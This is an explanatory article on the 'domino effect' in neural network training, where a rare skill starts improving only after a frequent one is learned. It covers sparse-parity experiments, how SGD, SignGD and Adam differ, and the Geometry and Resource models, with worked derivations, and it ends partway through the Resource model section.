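# The domino effect in neural network training: why some skills start improving only after others are learned

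## What was observed, and what counts as a domino effect

When a neural network trains on several tasks at once, performance on one task sometimes doesn't improve until the network has learned another, and then improves quickly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, named this pattern the domino effect. Researchers already knew that networks learn some abilities later than others, and that some abilities appear abruptly. The domino effect is the more specific claim that one skill starts improving when another has been learned.

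### Losses, gradients and optimizers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training consists of running examples through the network, computing a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient guides these adjustments by listing, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased.

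Training data usually call for more than one skill. Liu and colleagues write the loss in that case as a weighted sum,

$$\ell = \sum_i p_i\, L(s_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of skill $i$, meaning its share of the examples or its weight in the loss, and $s_i$ is the skill level, which runs from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (fully learned). $L$ is the loss on the examples that belong to the skill, for instance $(1-s_i)^2$. The formula assumes that every example belongs to exactly one skill, which is a simplification and one that the paper lists among its limitations. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a skill with frequency 0.1 contributes a gradient one tenth the size of the gradient from an equally hard, equally unlearned skill with frequency 1.

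An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves each weight against it, by an amount proportional to its size. Sign gradient descent (SignGD) keeps only the sign of each entry, so that every weight moves by the same amount. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of how large that gradient tends to be. Muon, by Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the update about equally strong in all of the matrix's independent directions. (In the terms of linear algebra, it makes the singular values of the update roughly equal; chizkidd (2026) contrasts this with Adam, which rescales each entry separately.)

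Differences between optimizers matter for rare skills. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD moves a weight with a gradient of 1 by 0.01 and a weight with a gradient of 0.1 by 0.001, while SignGD moves both by 0.01. Adam is closely related to SignGD and becomes SignGD when its averaging constants go to zero, according to *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020). The same paper found that Adam performed very similarly when modified to use one step size for all weights and only the signs of the averaged gradients. This relationship matters in practice because Adam remains one of the most commonly used optimizers in deep learning, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025).

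### Sparse parity

Much of the experimental work on the domino effect uses a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of random bits, and the correct answer is 1 if a few relevant positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number. For example, if the relevant positions in the string 01101001 are the second and fifth, the answer is 0 because both hold a one. Flipping the fifth bit changes the answer to 1, while flipping any of the six irrelevant bits has no effect. The network is given the strings and their answers but is not told which positions matter.

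On the parity task, a guess based on one relevant bit and one irrelevant bit is no better than a coin toss, because it has zero correlation with the correct answer. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task. In almost all of them, the error showed no visible improvement for a long time and then fell rapidly. Before the fall, SGD was gradually strengthening the network's response to the relevant bits, but that response was still too weak to affect the error.

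The learning curve for a single parity task has a flat start and a sudden rise even when the network is trained on nothing else, so a flat start alone isn't evidence that one skill depends on learning another first. The point where a skill "starts" on such a curve is where improvement becomes visible, and the weights may have begun to change long before then.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined many parities in one dataset by adding control bits to the front of the string. Exactly one control bit is on in each example, and it selects the set of positions that determines the answer. When they trained on 500 such parities at different frequencies, the loss on each had its own plateau and drop, while the average loss fell smoothly. To explain how the loss falls over training, they assumed that the number of steps needed to learn a skill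 is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the skill's frequency. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) derived a refined version from gradient descent, in which learning time is proportional to a skill's difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. Under both versions, a skill ten times rarer than an equally hard one should take ten times as long to learn.

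### The two-parity run

Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with Adam on two independent parities with relative frequencies of 1 and 0.1. The network began to improve rapidly on the second parity only after it had finished learning the first. It also finished learning the second far sooner than that parity's rarity would suggest. The paper says that this took "two more times" where one would expect ten, and a summary from the researchers' institute, the NSF AI Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, says it took twice as long as the first task.

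The expected ratio of ten comes from gradient descent. A skill that shares nothing with any other improves at a rate proportional to $p$, so dividing $p$ by ten makes its whole learning curve, including the plateau, ten times as long. If the frequent parity took 1,000 steps to learn, the rare one would be expected to take 10,000, but the observed ratio implies about 2,000.

But ten is the baseline for SGD, and this run used Adam. Kingma and Ba designed Adam so that rescaling the gradients doesn't change its steps. It divides by the typical size of each weight's gradients, so making them all ten times smaller has no effect. If each parity had its own weights, Adam would train the two at about the same speed, and they would finish at about the same time. A ratio of two is therefore surprisingly fast compared with the SGD baseline, but rather slow compared with Adam on separate weights. An explanation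 has to account for both the wait and the speed of learning after it.

The choice of optimizer has an equally clear effect in the paper's Geometry model, a simplified setting that represents each skill as a direction in the space of weights. The second skill's learning time grows roughly as $1/p$ under SGD, hardly depends on $p$ under SignGD once the skill is rare, and falls in between under Adam. Rarity isn't the only cause of the pattern, since Liu and colleagues also saw it among three equally frequent parities when the third combined the bits of the other two.

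### Three conditions

The paper describes the effect in words: some skills start right after others finish. To check that on a pair of learning curves one needs marks on the curves. Let a skill's onset be the time at which it reaches 10% of its final level, its completion the time at which it reaches 90%, and its rise time the interval between the two. A pair of skills shows a domino effect if

1. the second skill's onset comes after the first skill's completion,
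2. the gap between these two times is short compared with the time the first skill took, and
3. the second skill's rise time does not grow in proportion to its rarity.

The first condition alone is far too easy to meet. Skills that have nothing to do with one another can meet it, as a short calculation shows. Let the loss on each skill be $(1-s)^2$ and write $u = 1-s$ for the part still unlearned. The slope of $p(1-s)^2$ with respect to $s$ is $-2pu$, so in the limit of tiny steps gradient descent raises $s$ at the rate $2pu$. (This takes one unit of movement in the weights to raise the skill level by one unit; any other factor only changes the unit of time.) The solution is

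$$u = \exp(-2pt).$$

Onset occurs when $u = 0.9$, at $t = 0.053/p$, and completion occurs when $u = 0.1$, at $t = 1.15/p$.

| Frequency $p$ | Onset | Completion | Rise time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| 0.045 | 1.17 | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 115 | 110 |

One skill can finish before another starts without a domino effect. The skill of frequency 1 completes at time 1.15, while the skill of frequency 0.01 starts at 5.3 and completes at 115. Neither skill appears in the other's equation, so learning the first does not affect the second. The gap between them is more than three times the first skill's entire learning time, and the second skill rises a hundred times more slowly because its frequency is a hundred times lower.

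If the second skill's frequency is 0.045 instead of 0.01, it starts at 1.17, almost exactly when the first skill completes, so this pair also meets the second condition. The times coincide only because a skill on any curve of this shape takes about 22 times as long to complete as to start, and the two frequencies also differ by a factor of about 22. Only the second skill's rise time, 24.4 against 1.10 for the first, shows that the skills are unrelated.

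The second condition rules out the opposite case, where a rare skill rises fast but long after the first skill is learned. This could happen with a hard parity that has a long plateau. Its rapid rise would be real, but there would be little reason to connect it with learning the first skill.

Networks commonly learn tasks in order of frequency. When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 two-bit parities of differing frequency, it tended to learn the more frequent ones first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time), as their formula, difficulty divided by frequency, predicts. They also caution that a sharp transition on one task doesn't show whether the network has learned a single reusable computation or several partial ones. So even when two learning curves rise one after the other, the learning inside the network may overlap considerably.

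Independent skills are even easier to mistake for a domino effect when their learning curves begin with a plateau. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) analyzed skills that do not interact but start slowly and then accelerate, as parities do. They call training "stage-like" when each skill saturates before the next one emerges, and their illustration marks emergence at 5% and saturation at 95%. They show that non-interacting skills can meet this definition if they start from a small enough level. By their formula, if two skills start at a millionth of their final level and one is about 1.4 times as frequent as the other, the less frequent skill reaches 10% just as the more frequent one reaches 90%. The second skill then rises only 1.4 times more slowly than the first, so a single plot of the two looks very much like a domino effect.

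Varying the second skill's frequency settles such a case. In the model of Nam and colleagues, both the wait and the rise lengthen as $1/p$, so making the second skill ten times rarer makes both ten times longer. Under a domino effect, the rise time should barely change. A single run gives some of the same information if the two skills have a large frequency ratio, and the two-parity run does fairly well by that standard. Its ratio is ten, and the second parity starts after the first has finished and is done at twice the first one's time, so its rise time cannot be longer than the first parity's whole learning time.

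### The removal test

All three conditions concern the shape and timing of curves. They do not show that completing the first skill lets the second start improving. The institute's summary goes directly from the timing of the two parities to the statement that "Completing Task 1 accelerates Task 2", which may well be true but needs evidence beyond the timing.

Liu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the pattern. One is competition between skills that occur at different frequencies. The more frequent skill's gradient dominates the weight updates until that skill is learned, and the rarer skill improves once that gradient has shrunk. The other is dependence, in which the network builds the later skill from the earlier one. The timing could also be a coincidence, with each skill learned independently.

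A removal test, which trains the same network again without the first skill, can distinguish these explanations. If the skills were competing, the second should start improving sooner. If the second depended on the first, it should start later or never. If their schedules were separate, the second should start at the same time as before.

Deleting the first skill should not change the second skill's weight in the loss or its number of examples per batch. If the experimenter replaces the deleted examples with more examples of the second skill, SGD will learn that skill faster because it appears more often, whether or not the two skills were competing. The comparison should also be repeated, because one pair of runs could differ by chance. Barak and colleagues found that the time a network takes to learn a parity depends heavily on its random starting weights.

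In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) made a comparison that meets both requirements. They used Adam to train networks on four separate four-bit parities and the parity of all sixteen bits, and 27 of 40 networks learned the sixteen-bit task within two billion samples. Without the four simple tasks, none of 40 learned it. Each batch still held 2,000 sixteen-bit examples but was a fifth of its original size, so the same budget of samples covered five times as many steps. This is strong evidence that learning the sixteen-bit task depended on learning the simpler ones.

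The best evidence for separate schedules comes from Nam and colleagues. They fitted one constant to a network trained with SGD on a single parity, then used the fitted curve, changing only the frequency, to predict when each skill would emerge in a joint run on five parities. The predicted times matched well, although the network took longer than predicted to learn each skill completely. Although the parities emerged one after another, the other four evidently made little difference to when each one started.

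Other experiments resemble removal tests but are harder to interpret. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition, and replaced the thousands digit of the answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models then failed to learn any of the lower digits. This could mean that the lower digits depend on the thousands digit, or only that they compete with it during training. The models were still trained to predict the random digit, which they could never learn to do, so it kept adding noise to the updates for the whole run. That could prevent them from learning the lower digits even if the digits were only competing. Leaving the thousands digit out of the loss would distinguish the two explanations.

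A delay in the second skill after the first is removed also does not prove that the second logically requires the first. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023), practice on the tens digit of a sum improved a model's performance on the ones digit, although the ones digit can be worked out without the tens. The test detects whether one skill helps a particular network learn another. An unchanged onset is also ambiguous, because two skills might both help and compete with each other, and these effects could roughly cancel.

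Liu and colleagues came close to a removal test for competition by keeping both skills but giving each its own weights. Their network had to output the squares of two numbers, the second of which was zero in 99% of the examples. In an ordinary network trained with Adam, the second square took at least twice as long to learn as the first in nearly all of 100 runs. When they split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number, the two squares took about the same time in most runs. This is the change we would expect if the skills had been competing, because the rare skill in its own half trains as if the frequent one were absent. But the ratio of learning times alone does not show how much of the change came from learning the second square faster and how much from learning the first more slowly in a smaller network.

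## Competition between skills for the same weight update

Unrelated skills, such as squaring two separate numbers, can interfere with each other because the optimizer makes a single update to weights that both use.

Skills interfere little with each other under gradient descent, which adds their gradients and moves the weights in proportion to the sum. If two skills' gradients are perpendicular, each gradient's part of the step improves its own skill and doesn't affect the other. SignGD also adds the gradients, but then keeps only the sign of each entry in the sum. Where the two gradients have opposite signs in an entry, the larger one determines which way that weight moves, and the smaller one has no effect.

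### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the loss

$$\ell = x^2 + 0.01\,y^2, \qquad x = a+b, \quad y = a-b.$$

Here $x$ is the unlearned part of a frequent skill, and $y$ is the unlearned part of a skill a hundred times rarer. Training starts at $a=1$, $b=0$, so $x$ and $y$ both start at 1, and both should end at 0. The gradient has two entries,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = 2x + 0.02y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = 2x - 0.02y,$$

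which are 2.02 and 1.98 at the start. Both are positive, so SignGD lowers both parameters by the same amount, say 0.001. Their sum $x$ falls by 0.002, and their difference $y$ doesn't change. Every further step does the same until $x$ is down to about 0.01. Then $0.02y$ exceeds $2x$, the second entry turns negative, and SignGD starts to raise $b$ while it lowers $a$. This takes 0.002 off $y$ at each step and leaves $x$ where it is, apart from an occasional step that keeps $x$ at about a hundredth of $y$.

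Each step reduces either $x$ or $y$ by 0.002, and the two have a total distance of 2 to cover, so training takes 1,000 steps, twice the 500 that $x$ would need by itself. The frequent skill reaches 90% at step 450. The rare skill reaches 10% at about step 545 and 90% at about step 950, so each skill rises in roughly 400 steps although one is a hundred times rarer. All three conditions for a domino effect hold. In the removal test, dropping the $x^2$ term makes $y$ fall from the first step, and the rare skill reaches 90% at step 450 instead of 950, as expected for competing skills.

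This happens only when the frequencies are far apart. If the weight on $y^2$ is 0.5 instead of 0.01, SignGD switches when $x$ is still 0.5, and from then on $x$ and $y$ fall together, with $x$ half of $y$.

Now let $a$ and $b$ themselves be the unlearned parts of the two skills, with loss $a^2 + 0.01b^2$ and both starting at 1. The gradient entries are $2a$ and $0.02b$. Both are positive, and SignGD uses only their signs, so $a$ and $b$ each fall by 0.001 per step and reach zero together at step 1,000, despite the hundredfold difference in gradient size. With the same optimizer and frequencies, giving each skill its own parameter removes the domino effect.

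(The rare skill finishes at step 1,000 in both versions, but that is partly an accident of units, because $x=a+b$ also stretches distances. With $x=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $y=(a-b)/\sqrt2$, again both starting at 1, the frequent skill takes about 707 steps and the rare one finishes at about 1,414. Mixing the parameters then speeds up the frequent skill and delays the rare one.)

### What rotation changes

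Liu and colleagues ran a version with four skills and the loss

$$\ell = x_1^2 + 0.1\,x_2^2 + 0.01\,x_3^2 + 0.001\,x_4^2.$$

In one case, called basis-aligned, the optimizer adjusted the four $x$'s directly. In the other, it adjusted four parameters $\theta$, which a rotation turned into the $x$'s. The rotation was a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus ones whose rows are perpendicular to each other, which needs a factor of one half to be a true rotation. With SignGD, the four terms fell at the same pace in the basis-aligned case. In the rotated case, they fell one after another, each starting when the one before it was close to zero.

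The sequence is so clean because all entries of a Hadamard matrix have the same absolute value, so every parameter affects every skill equally strongly. At the start, $x_1$ contributes ten times as much as $x_2$ to each gradient entry, and more than the other three combined, so it determines the sign of all four entries. The resulting step changes $x_1$ by twice the step size and leaves the other three unchanged.

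SGD produced the same curves in both cases. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof that it has to. Rotating the parameters by a matrix $R$ also rotates the gradient by $R$, so a step from the rotated point is

$$Rw - \eta R\nabla f(w) = R\,\bigl(w - \eta \nabla f(w)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is the original step, rotated. The argument fails for SignGD because taking signs and rotating don't commute. The gradient $(1, 0)$ has the signs $(1, 0)$, but after a turn of 45 degrees it becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$, with the signs $(1, 1)$. According to *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), reordering the parameters leaves the behavior of Adam and SignGD unchanged, but rotating them in general does not. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See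 the Basis, but Adam Does*, proved a broader version for models that multiply two weight matrices together: no rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry separately can be indifferent to rotation. (Gradient descent and Muon both pass Singh's test.)

Whether SignGD learns independent skills together or in sequence depends on how the skills align with the parameters, which the loss on each skill doesn't show.

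### The Geometry model

A real network has far more than four parameters, and there is no reason for its skills to form a Hadamard matrix. The Geometry model of Liu and colleagues replaces the special rotation with random directions. Each skill $i$ has a task vector $t_i$, a direction in the space of all parameters, and its skill level is how far the parameters have moved along that direction since the start of training:

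$$s_i = (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot t_i, \qquad \ell = \sum_i p_i\,(1-s_i)^2.$$

The paper supports this linear picture by citing work on task arithmetic, in which researchers add and subtract such directions to steer a model's behavior. That work used pretrained models, so it is weaker evidence about how a network learns skills from scratch.

The two-skill runs used 1,000 parameters and two random task vectors, made perpendicular and scaled to length one. Moving along one task vector therefore leaves the other skill unchanged, so any interference has to come from the optimizer. The runs used batches of 128 and skill frequencies of 0.5/0.5, 0.9/0.1 and 0.95/0.05.

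As the rare skill became rarer, the ratio of the two learning times leveled off near 2 with SignGD. It kept growing roughly as $1/p$ with SGD, and more slowly with Adam.

### How much the frequent skill slows the rare one

A short calculation explains the value of 2. It follows from the model's assumptions, although Liu and colleagues do not give it. Entry $j$ of the gradient is proportional to $p_1u_1t_{1j} + p_2u_2t_{2j}$, with $u = 1-s$ as before. SignGD moves parameter $j$ by $\eta$ in the direction given by the sign of this sum. The rare skill's progress in one step is then

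$$\Delta s_2 = \eta \sum_j t_{2j}\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(p_1u_1t_{1j} + p_2u_2t_{2j}\bigr).$$

The entries of random task vectors behave almost like independent draws from a bell curve. For such numbers, the average of $t_{2j}$ times the sign of the sum is proportional to the correlation between $t_{2j}$ and the sum. The rare skill therefore learns at a fraction

$$\frac{p_2u_2}{\sqrt{(p_1u_1)^2 + (p_2u_2)^2}}$$

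of the speed it would have if trained alone. At frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 this is about 0.11 at the start, while the frequent skill learns at 0.99 of its full speed. As $u_1$ shrinks, the rare skill's fraction rises toward 1.

The rare skill is slowed by a factor of nine at first, whereas in the two-parameter example it stopped completely. In that example, both parameters mattered equally to both skills, so the frequent skill's gradient was larger in both entries. Random task vectors have entries of many different sizes, so some parameters barely matter to the frequent skill but matter a lot to the rare one. For those parameters, the rare skill's gradient determines the sign of the update even at the start.

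The same formula with $p_1u_1$ in the numerator gives the frequent skill's speed, and the squares of the two speeds add up to 1. On a plot of $u_1$ against $u_2$, training therefore moves at a constant speed of 1, so the learning time equals the length of the path. Gradient descent would take the same path, because SignGD here divides both skills' rates by the same number. If the frequencies are equal, the path is the diagonal of a square, with length 1.41. If they are very unequal, it runs along two sides of the square, first down $u_1$ and then down $u_2$, so the frequent skill is learned after a length of 1 and the rare one after 2. Gradient descent moves along the path at a speed proportional to the size of the gradient, which is tiny along the second side.

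The table gives the times for several pairs of frequencies. One unit is the time a skill would take to go from 0 to 1 if trained alone with SignGD.

| Frequencies | Frequent skill completes | Rare skill's onset | Rare skill completes | Ratio of completion times | Ratio under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.14 | 1.27 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.64 | 1.7 | 9 |
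| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.74 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.1 | 99 |

(With completion marked at 90%, the ratio levels off at 2.1. It approaches exactly 2 as the mark moves toward 100%.)

At 0.9/0.1 the rare skill reaches 10% when the frequent one is only about 61% learned, so the pair fails the first condition for a domino effect. At 0.95/0.05 it fails narrowly. The rare skill's onset comes after the frequent skill's completion only when their frequencies differ by a factor of about 22. This is the same factor as for independent skills under gradient descent, because the path is the same. SignGD changes the rise time, however. The rare skill takes 1.02 units to rise at 0.9/0.1 and 0.80 at 0.99/0.01, whereas under gradient descent the rise would keep getting longer. These numbers fit reasonably well with the description by Liu and colleagues that the rare skill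 "appears to start making rapid progress" once the frequent one is complete, although the rare skill can start improving before then.

The calculation assumes many parameters, small steps and no batch noise. It agrees with a more rigorous analysis of a related problem. *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (Xiao, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) studies linear regression with sign-based SGD and many parameters. It finds that, on average, sign-based SGD moves much like SGD with each step divided by the typical size of the gradient and each parameter rescaled separately. After a random rotation, the rescaling becomes nearly the same for every parameter, and the advantage it can give on unequally scaled problems disappears.

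### Counting aligned parameters

Liu and colleagues showed the competition directly by counting what they call gradient-aligned dimensions. A skill's count is the number of parameters where its gradient has the same sign as the total gradient, minus the number where the signs differ. In their SignGD runs, the frequent skill's count started high, then fell as the rare skill's count rose.

The two counts always add up to about 1,000, the number of parameters, for a simple reason. Two random task vectors have the same sign in about 500 of the 1,000 entries. In those, the total gradient has that sign too, and both skills benefit. In the other 500, exactly one of the two skills agrees with the total. At the start of a 0.9/0.1 run, the same bell-curve assumption puts the rare skill's sign ahead in only about 35 of these contested entries. It therefore agrees with the total in 535 and disagrees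 in 465, for a count of 70, against 930 for the frequent skill. (The rare skill's speed is 11% rather than 7% because the entries in which it prevails are mostly ones that matter a lot to it.)

Liu and colleagues interpret the parameters as a fixed stock of resources divided among the skills according to the size of each skill's gradient. They built the simpler Resource model on this idea.

Experiments with the Geometry model also included up to ten skills, with the frequency of the $i$-th skill proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The domino effect appeared only for large $\alpha$ and among the first few skills, and the other learning curves were smoother. This would be expected if the effect needs a large gap in frequency. With $\alpha = 4$, the first skill is 16 times as frequent as the second, the second about 5 times as frequent as the third, and the third about 3 times as frequent as the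 fourth. Later skills are close enough in frequency for their learning to overlap.

### Skills that have their own parameters

If this account is right, the domino effect should vanish when each skill depends on its own parameter. Liu and colleagues tested this in a version of the Geometry model with 1,000 skills, and the skills improved at a similar pace. The loss was higher early in training than with random task vectors, because most of the parameters were no longer used to improve the frequent skills, but it was lower later.

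Language models have something close to this arrangement. The last layer has a separate row of weights for each word (strictly, each token) the model can predict, and the examples of a word mainly affect that word's row. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, describe the simplest case as a weighted sum of squares with one parameter per class. Each step of gradient descent multiplies parameter $k$ by $1-\alpha\pi_k$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\pi_k$ the frequency of the class. Sign descent moves it by the same amount whatever $\pi_k$ is. They saw a corresponding difference when they trained a small GPT-2 model, where SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency.

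Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, simplified a small transformer until each word had one adjustable number, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. They still found a gap between SignGD and gradient descent. They proved that, for a vocabulary of $d$ words, the error after $T$ steps of SignGD is at most of order $(\log d)^2/T$ (up to further logarithmic factors), while gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to $d$. In both studies, SignGD lets rare and common words improve side by side because it ignores the size of the gradient, but when parameters are shared, the same property produces the domino effect.

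Small batches limit the benefit for rare words. A word's score gets a large push upward in batches that contain the word and a small push downward in batches that don't. SGD adds these pushes up correctly, but SignGD makes them equally large. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) proves that, in the model with one score per word, SignGD keeps lowering the score of every word that appears in fewer than half of the batches, however low the word's predicted probability already is. The Geometry model doesn't have this problem, because a skill that is missing from a batch contributes nothing to the gradient.

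It is harder to tell how well a whole network's parameters line up with its skills. Maes and colleagues tested alignment indirectly by randomly rotating the gradients before passing them to Adam, then rotating the resulting updates back. If the original parameters were no better aligned than random directions, this should have made no difference. Training slowed by 16% for a GPT-2 model and by 96% for a vision transformer, but hardly at all for a ResNet-50, an older type of image network. GPT-2 trained faster with a rotation computed from the gradients than with no rotation. The parameters of transformers therefore seem to be partly aligned with whatever Adam benefits from, though not as well as they could be. The experiment measured only the overall loss, not separate skills, so it doesn't show whether rotation would also make skills emerge more sequentially.

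### The difficulty with Adam

The competition account fits SignGD well, but the two-parity run it was meant to explain used Adam. Liu and colleagues state in a figure caption that SignGD gives robust domino effects in the Geometry model, "while SGD and Adam do not."

The difference probably comes from Adam's memory of past gradients. *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026) writes Adam's update as the sign of the current gradient plus terms that depend on past gradients, with an extra term when its two running averages have different lengths, as they do by default. The average of the gradients covers about 10 steps, and the average of their squares, which sets the divisor, covers about 1,000. When the frequent skill's gradient fades, the divisor stays large long afterward and keeps the steps for the rare skill small. Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*,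 proved that this can happen in a simple example with rare large gradients, where the expected progress per step shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the memory's length.

The effect should be strong in the Geometry model. At the learning rate of 0.0003 that Liu and colleagues used for both SignGD and Adam, SignGD takes only about 130 steps to learn one skill on its own. Adam's memory therefore still covers all of the frequent skill's training when the model starts learning the rare skill. At frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the remembered gradient in a typical parameter is then roughly five times as large as the rare skill's gradient.

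This could reconcile the model with the parity run. If learning takes many thousands of steps, a memory of 1,000 steps is relatively short, and Adam should behave more like SignGD. The paper doesn't give the length of the two-parity run, but its run with three parities, also trained with Adam, lasted more than 2,000 steps. An easy test would be to lower Adam's learning rate in the Geometry model. If this is right, the domino effect should become clearer. The runs on two squares are consistent with a partial effect of memory, since their ratio of learning times was almost always 2 or more, whereas the model's ratio under SignGD approaches 2 from below.

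Liu and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their models. The Geometry model treats skills as independent, so it can't represent a skill that builds on another. It describes performance only on the training data, so it can't account for overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. Its losses are also convex, meaning they have a single valley and no flat stretches on the way down.

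Convexity matters most for the parity result. A skill trained alone in the Geometry model improves from the first step, while a parity trained alone plateaus first, so plateaus may explain some or all of the rare parity's delay. Training the rare parity without the frequent one could separate this explanation from competition. If competition causes the delay, the rare parity should finish in about half the time it took in the joint run, because Adam largely ignores the overall size of the gradient.

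## The Resource model and the strict Domino model

The Geometry model follows every parameter, which is more detail than the competition account needs. If parameters are a stock of resources and each skill gets a share in proportion to its gradient, the skill levels alone are enough to describe training. Liu and colleagues turned this idea into the Resource model:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}.$$

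As before, $u_i = 1-s_i$ is the unlearned part of skill $i$ and $p_i$ is its frequency. The product $p_iu_i$ represents the size of the skill's gradient, because the slope of $p_i(1-s_i)^2$ is proportional to it. The sum runs over all skills, including skill $i$. The constant $N_0$ represents resources that go to no skill. The constant $\eta$ is the speed at which a skill improves when it has all the resources, so a skill trained alone with $N_0=0$ takes time $1/\eta$ to learn. In this section, $\eta$ is proportional to the optimizer's step size but not equal to it. In a variant for skills that build on others, Liu and colleagues multiply the numerator by a factor that depends on the levels of the prerequisite skills.

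### The waste term

SignGD moves every parameter by a full step, even when noise has given the gradient the wrong sign. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues proved in *signSGD* (2018) that the probability of a wrong sign is at most $\sigma/|g|$, where $g$ is the true gradient of that parameter and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and $g$ is a tenth of $\sigma$. The sign is then right in 54% of steps and wrong in 46%, so only 8% of the movement is net progress. With a batch four times as large, $\sigma$ halves and net progress rises to 16%. More noise and smaller batches should therefore both raise $N_0$.

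When noise is this strong, the average movement is roughly proportional to $g$, as it is under gradient descent. $N_0$ has the same effect in the Resource model. Once $\sum_j p_ju_j$ is far below $N_0$, the equation becomes $du_i/dt \approx -(\eta/N_0)\,p_iu_i$, which is gradient descent with time rescaled.

Xiao and colleagues give some independent support for a term of this kind. In their equations for linear regression with sign-based SGD, the rate at which the error shrinks in each direction is divided by the same quantity, $\sqrt{2R}$, where $R$ is the remaining error. Adding bell-curve noise of variance $v^2$ to the training answers changes this divisor to $\sqrt{2R+v^2}$, so it no longer goes to zero as training succeeds. The error also shrinks faster with larger batches, at a rate roughly proportional to the square root of the batch size.

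Liu and colleagues found that $N_0$ also grows with the learning rate, unless the learning rate is very small. They use this to explain why practitioners lower the learning rate during training. Without waste, all the skill levels together rise at the rate $\eta$, and with waste they rise at

$$\eta\,\frac{\sum_j p_ju_j}{\sum_j p_ju_j+N_0}.$$

If $N_0$ grows as $\eta^2$, the $\eta$ that maximizes this is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_j p_ju_j}$, which falls as the network learns. If $N_0$ grows only in proportion to $\eta$, a larger $\eta$ is always at least slightly better. But lowering the learning rate does help large language models, so Liu and colleagues infer that $N_0$ probably grows faster than linearly with $\eta$ in those models.

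In the regression theory, however, a constant learning rate leaves an error that further training steps can't remove. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, found that this error is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training reduces the error. In the Resource model, every $u_i$ eventually goes to zero whatever the value of $N_0$, so the waste term can describe learning that slows down but not learning that stops before it is complete.

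### The conserved relation and the time formula

The divisor is the same for every skill at any given moment, and this makes the model solvable. Dividing each equation by $p_iu_i$ gives

$$\frac{1}{p_i}\frac{d\ln u_i}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{\sum_j p_ju_j+N_0}.$$

The right side doesn't depend on $i$. All skills start at $u_i=1$, where $\ln u_i=0$, so $(\ln u_i)/p_i$ stays equal across skills throughout training. Equivalently, $u_i^{1/p_i}$ has a common value $C$, which falls from 1 toward 0. For two skills,

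$$u_2 = u_1^{\,p_2/p_1}.$$

This conserved relation gives the level of one skill from the level of the other, without reference to time. It holds for each pair of skills, no matter how many others the network is learning.

To recover the time, substitute $u_j = C^{p_j}$ into the equation and write $\tau = -\ln C$. Then

$$\eta\,dt = \Bigl(\sum_j p_j e^{-p_j\tau} + N_0\Bigr)d\tau,$$

and integrating from $\tau=0$ gives

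$$\eta t = \sum_j\bigl(1-C^{p_j}\bigr) - N_0\ln C.$$

The first term is the sum of the skill levels, because $1-C^{p_j}=s_j$. When $N_0=0$, the skill levels add up to $\eta t$, so total skill grows at a constant rate and the frequencies determine only how it is divided among the skills.

### Two skills without waste

Suppose the first skill is ten times as frequent as the second and $N_0=0$. The frequent skill completes when $u_1=0.1$. By then $u_2=0.1^{0.1}=0.79$, so the network has already learned 21% of the rare skill. The two skill levels add up to $0.9+0.21=1.11$, which is also the elapsed time in units of $1/\eta$. When the rare skill reaches 0.9 and completes, the frequent skill is at practically 1, so the elapsed time is $1+0.9=1.9$. The rare skill therefore takes 1.7 times as long as the frequent one.

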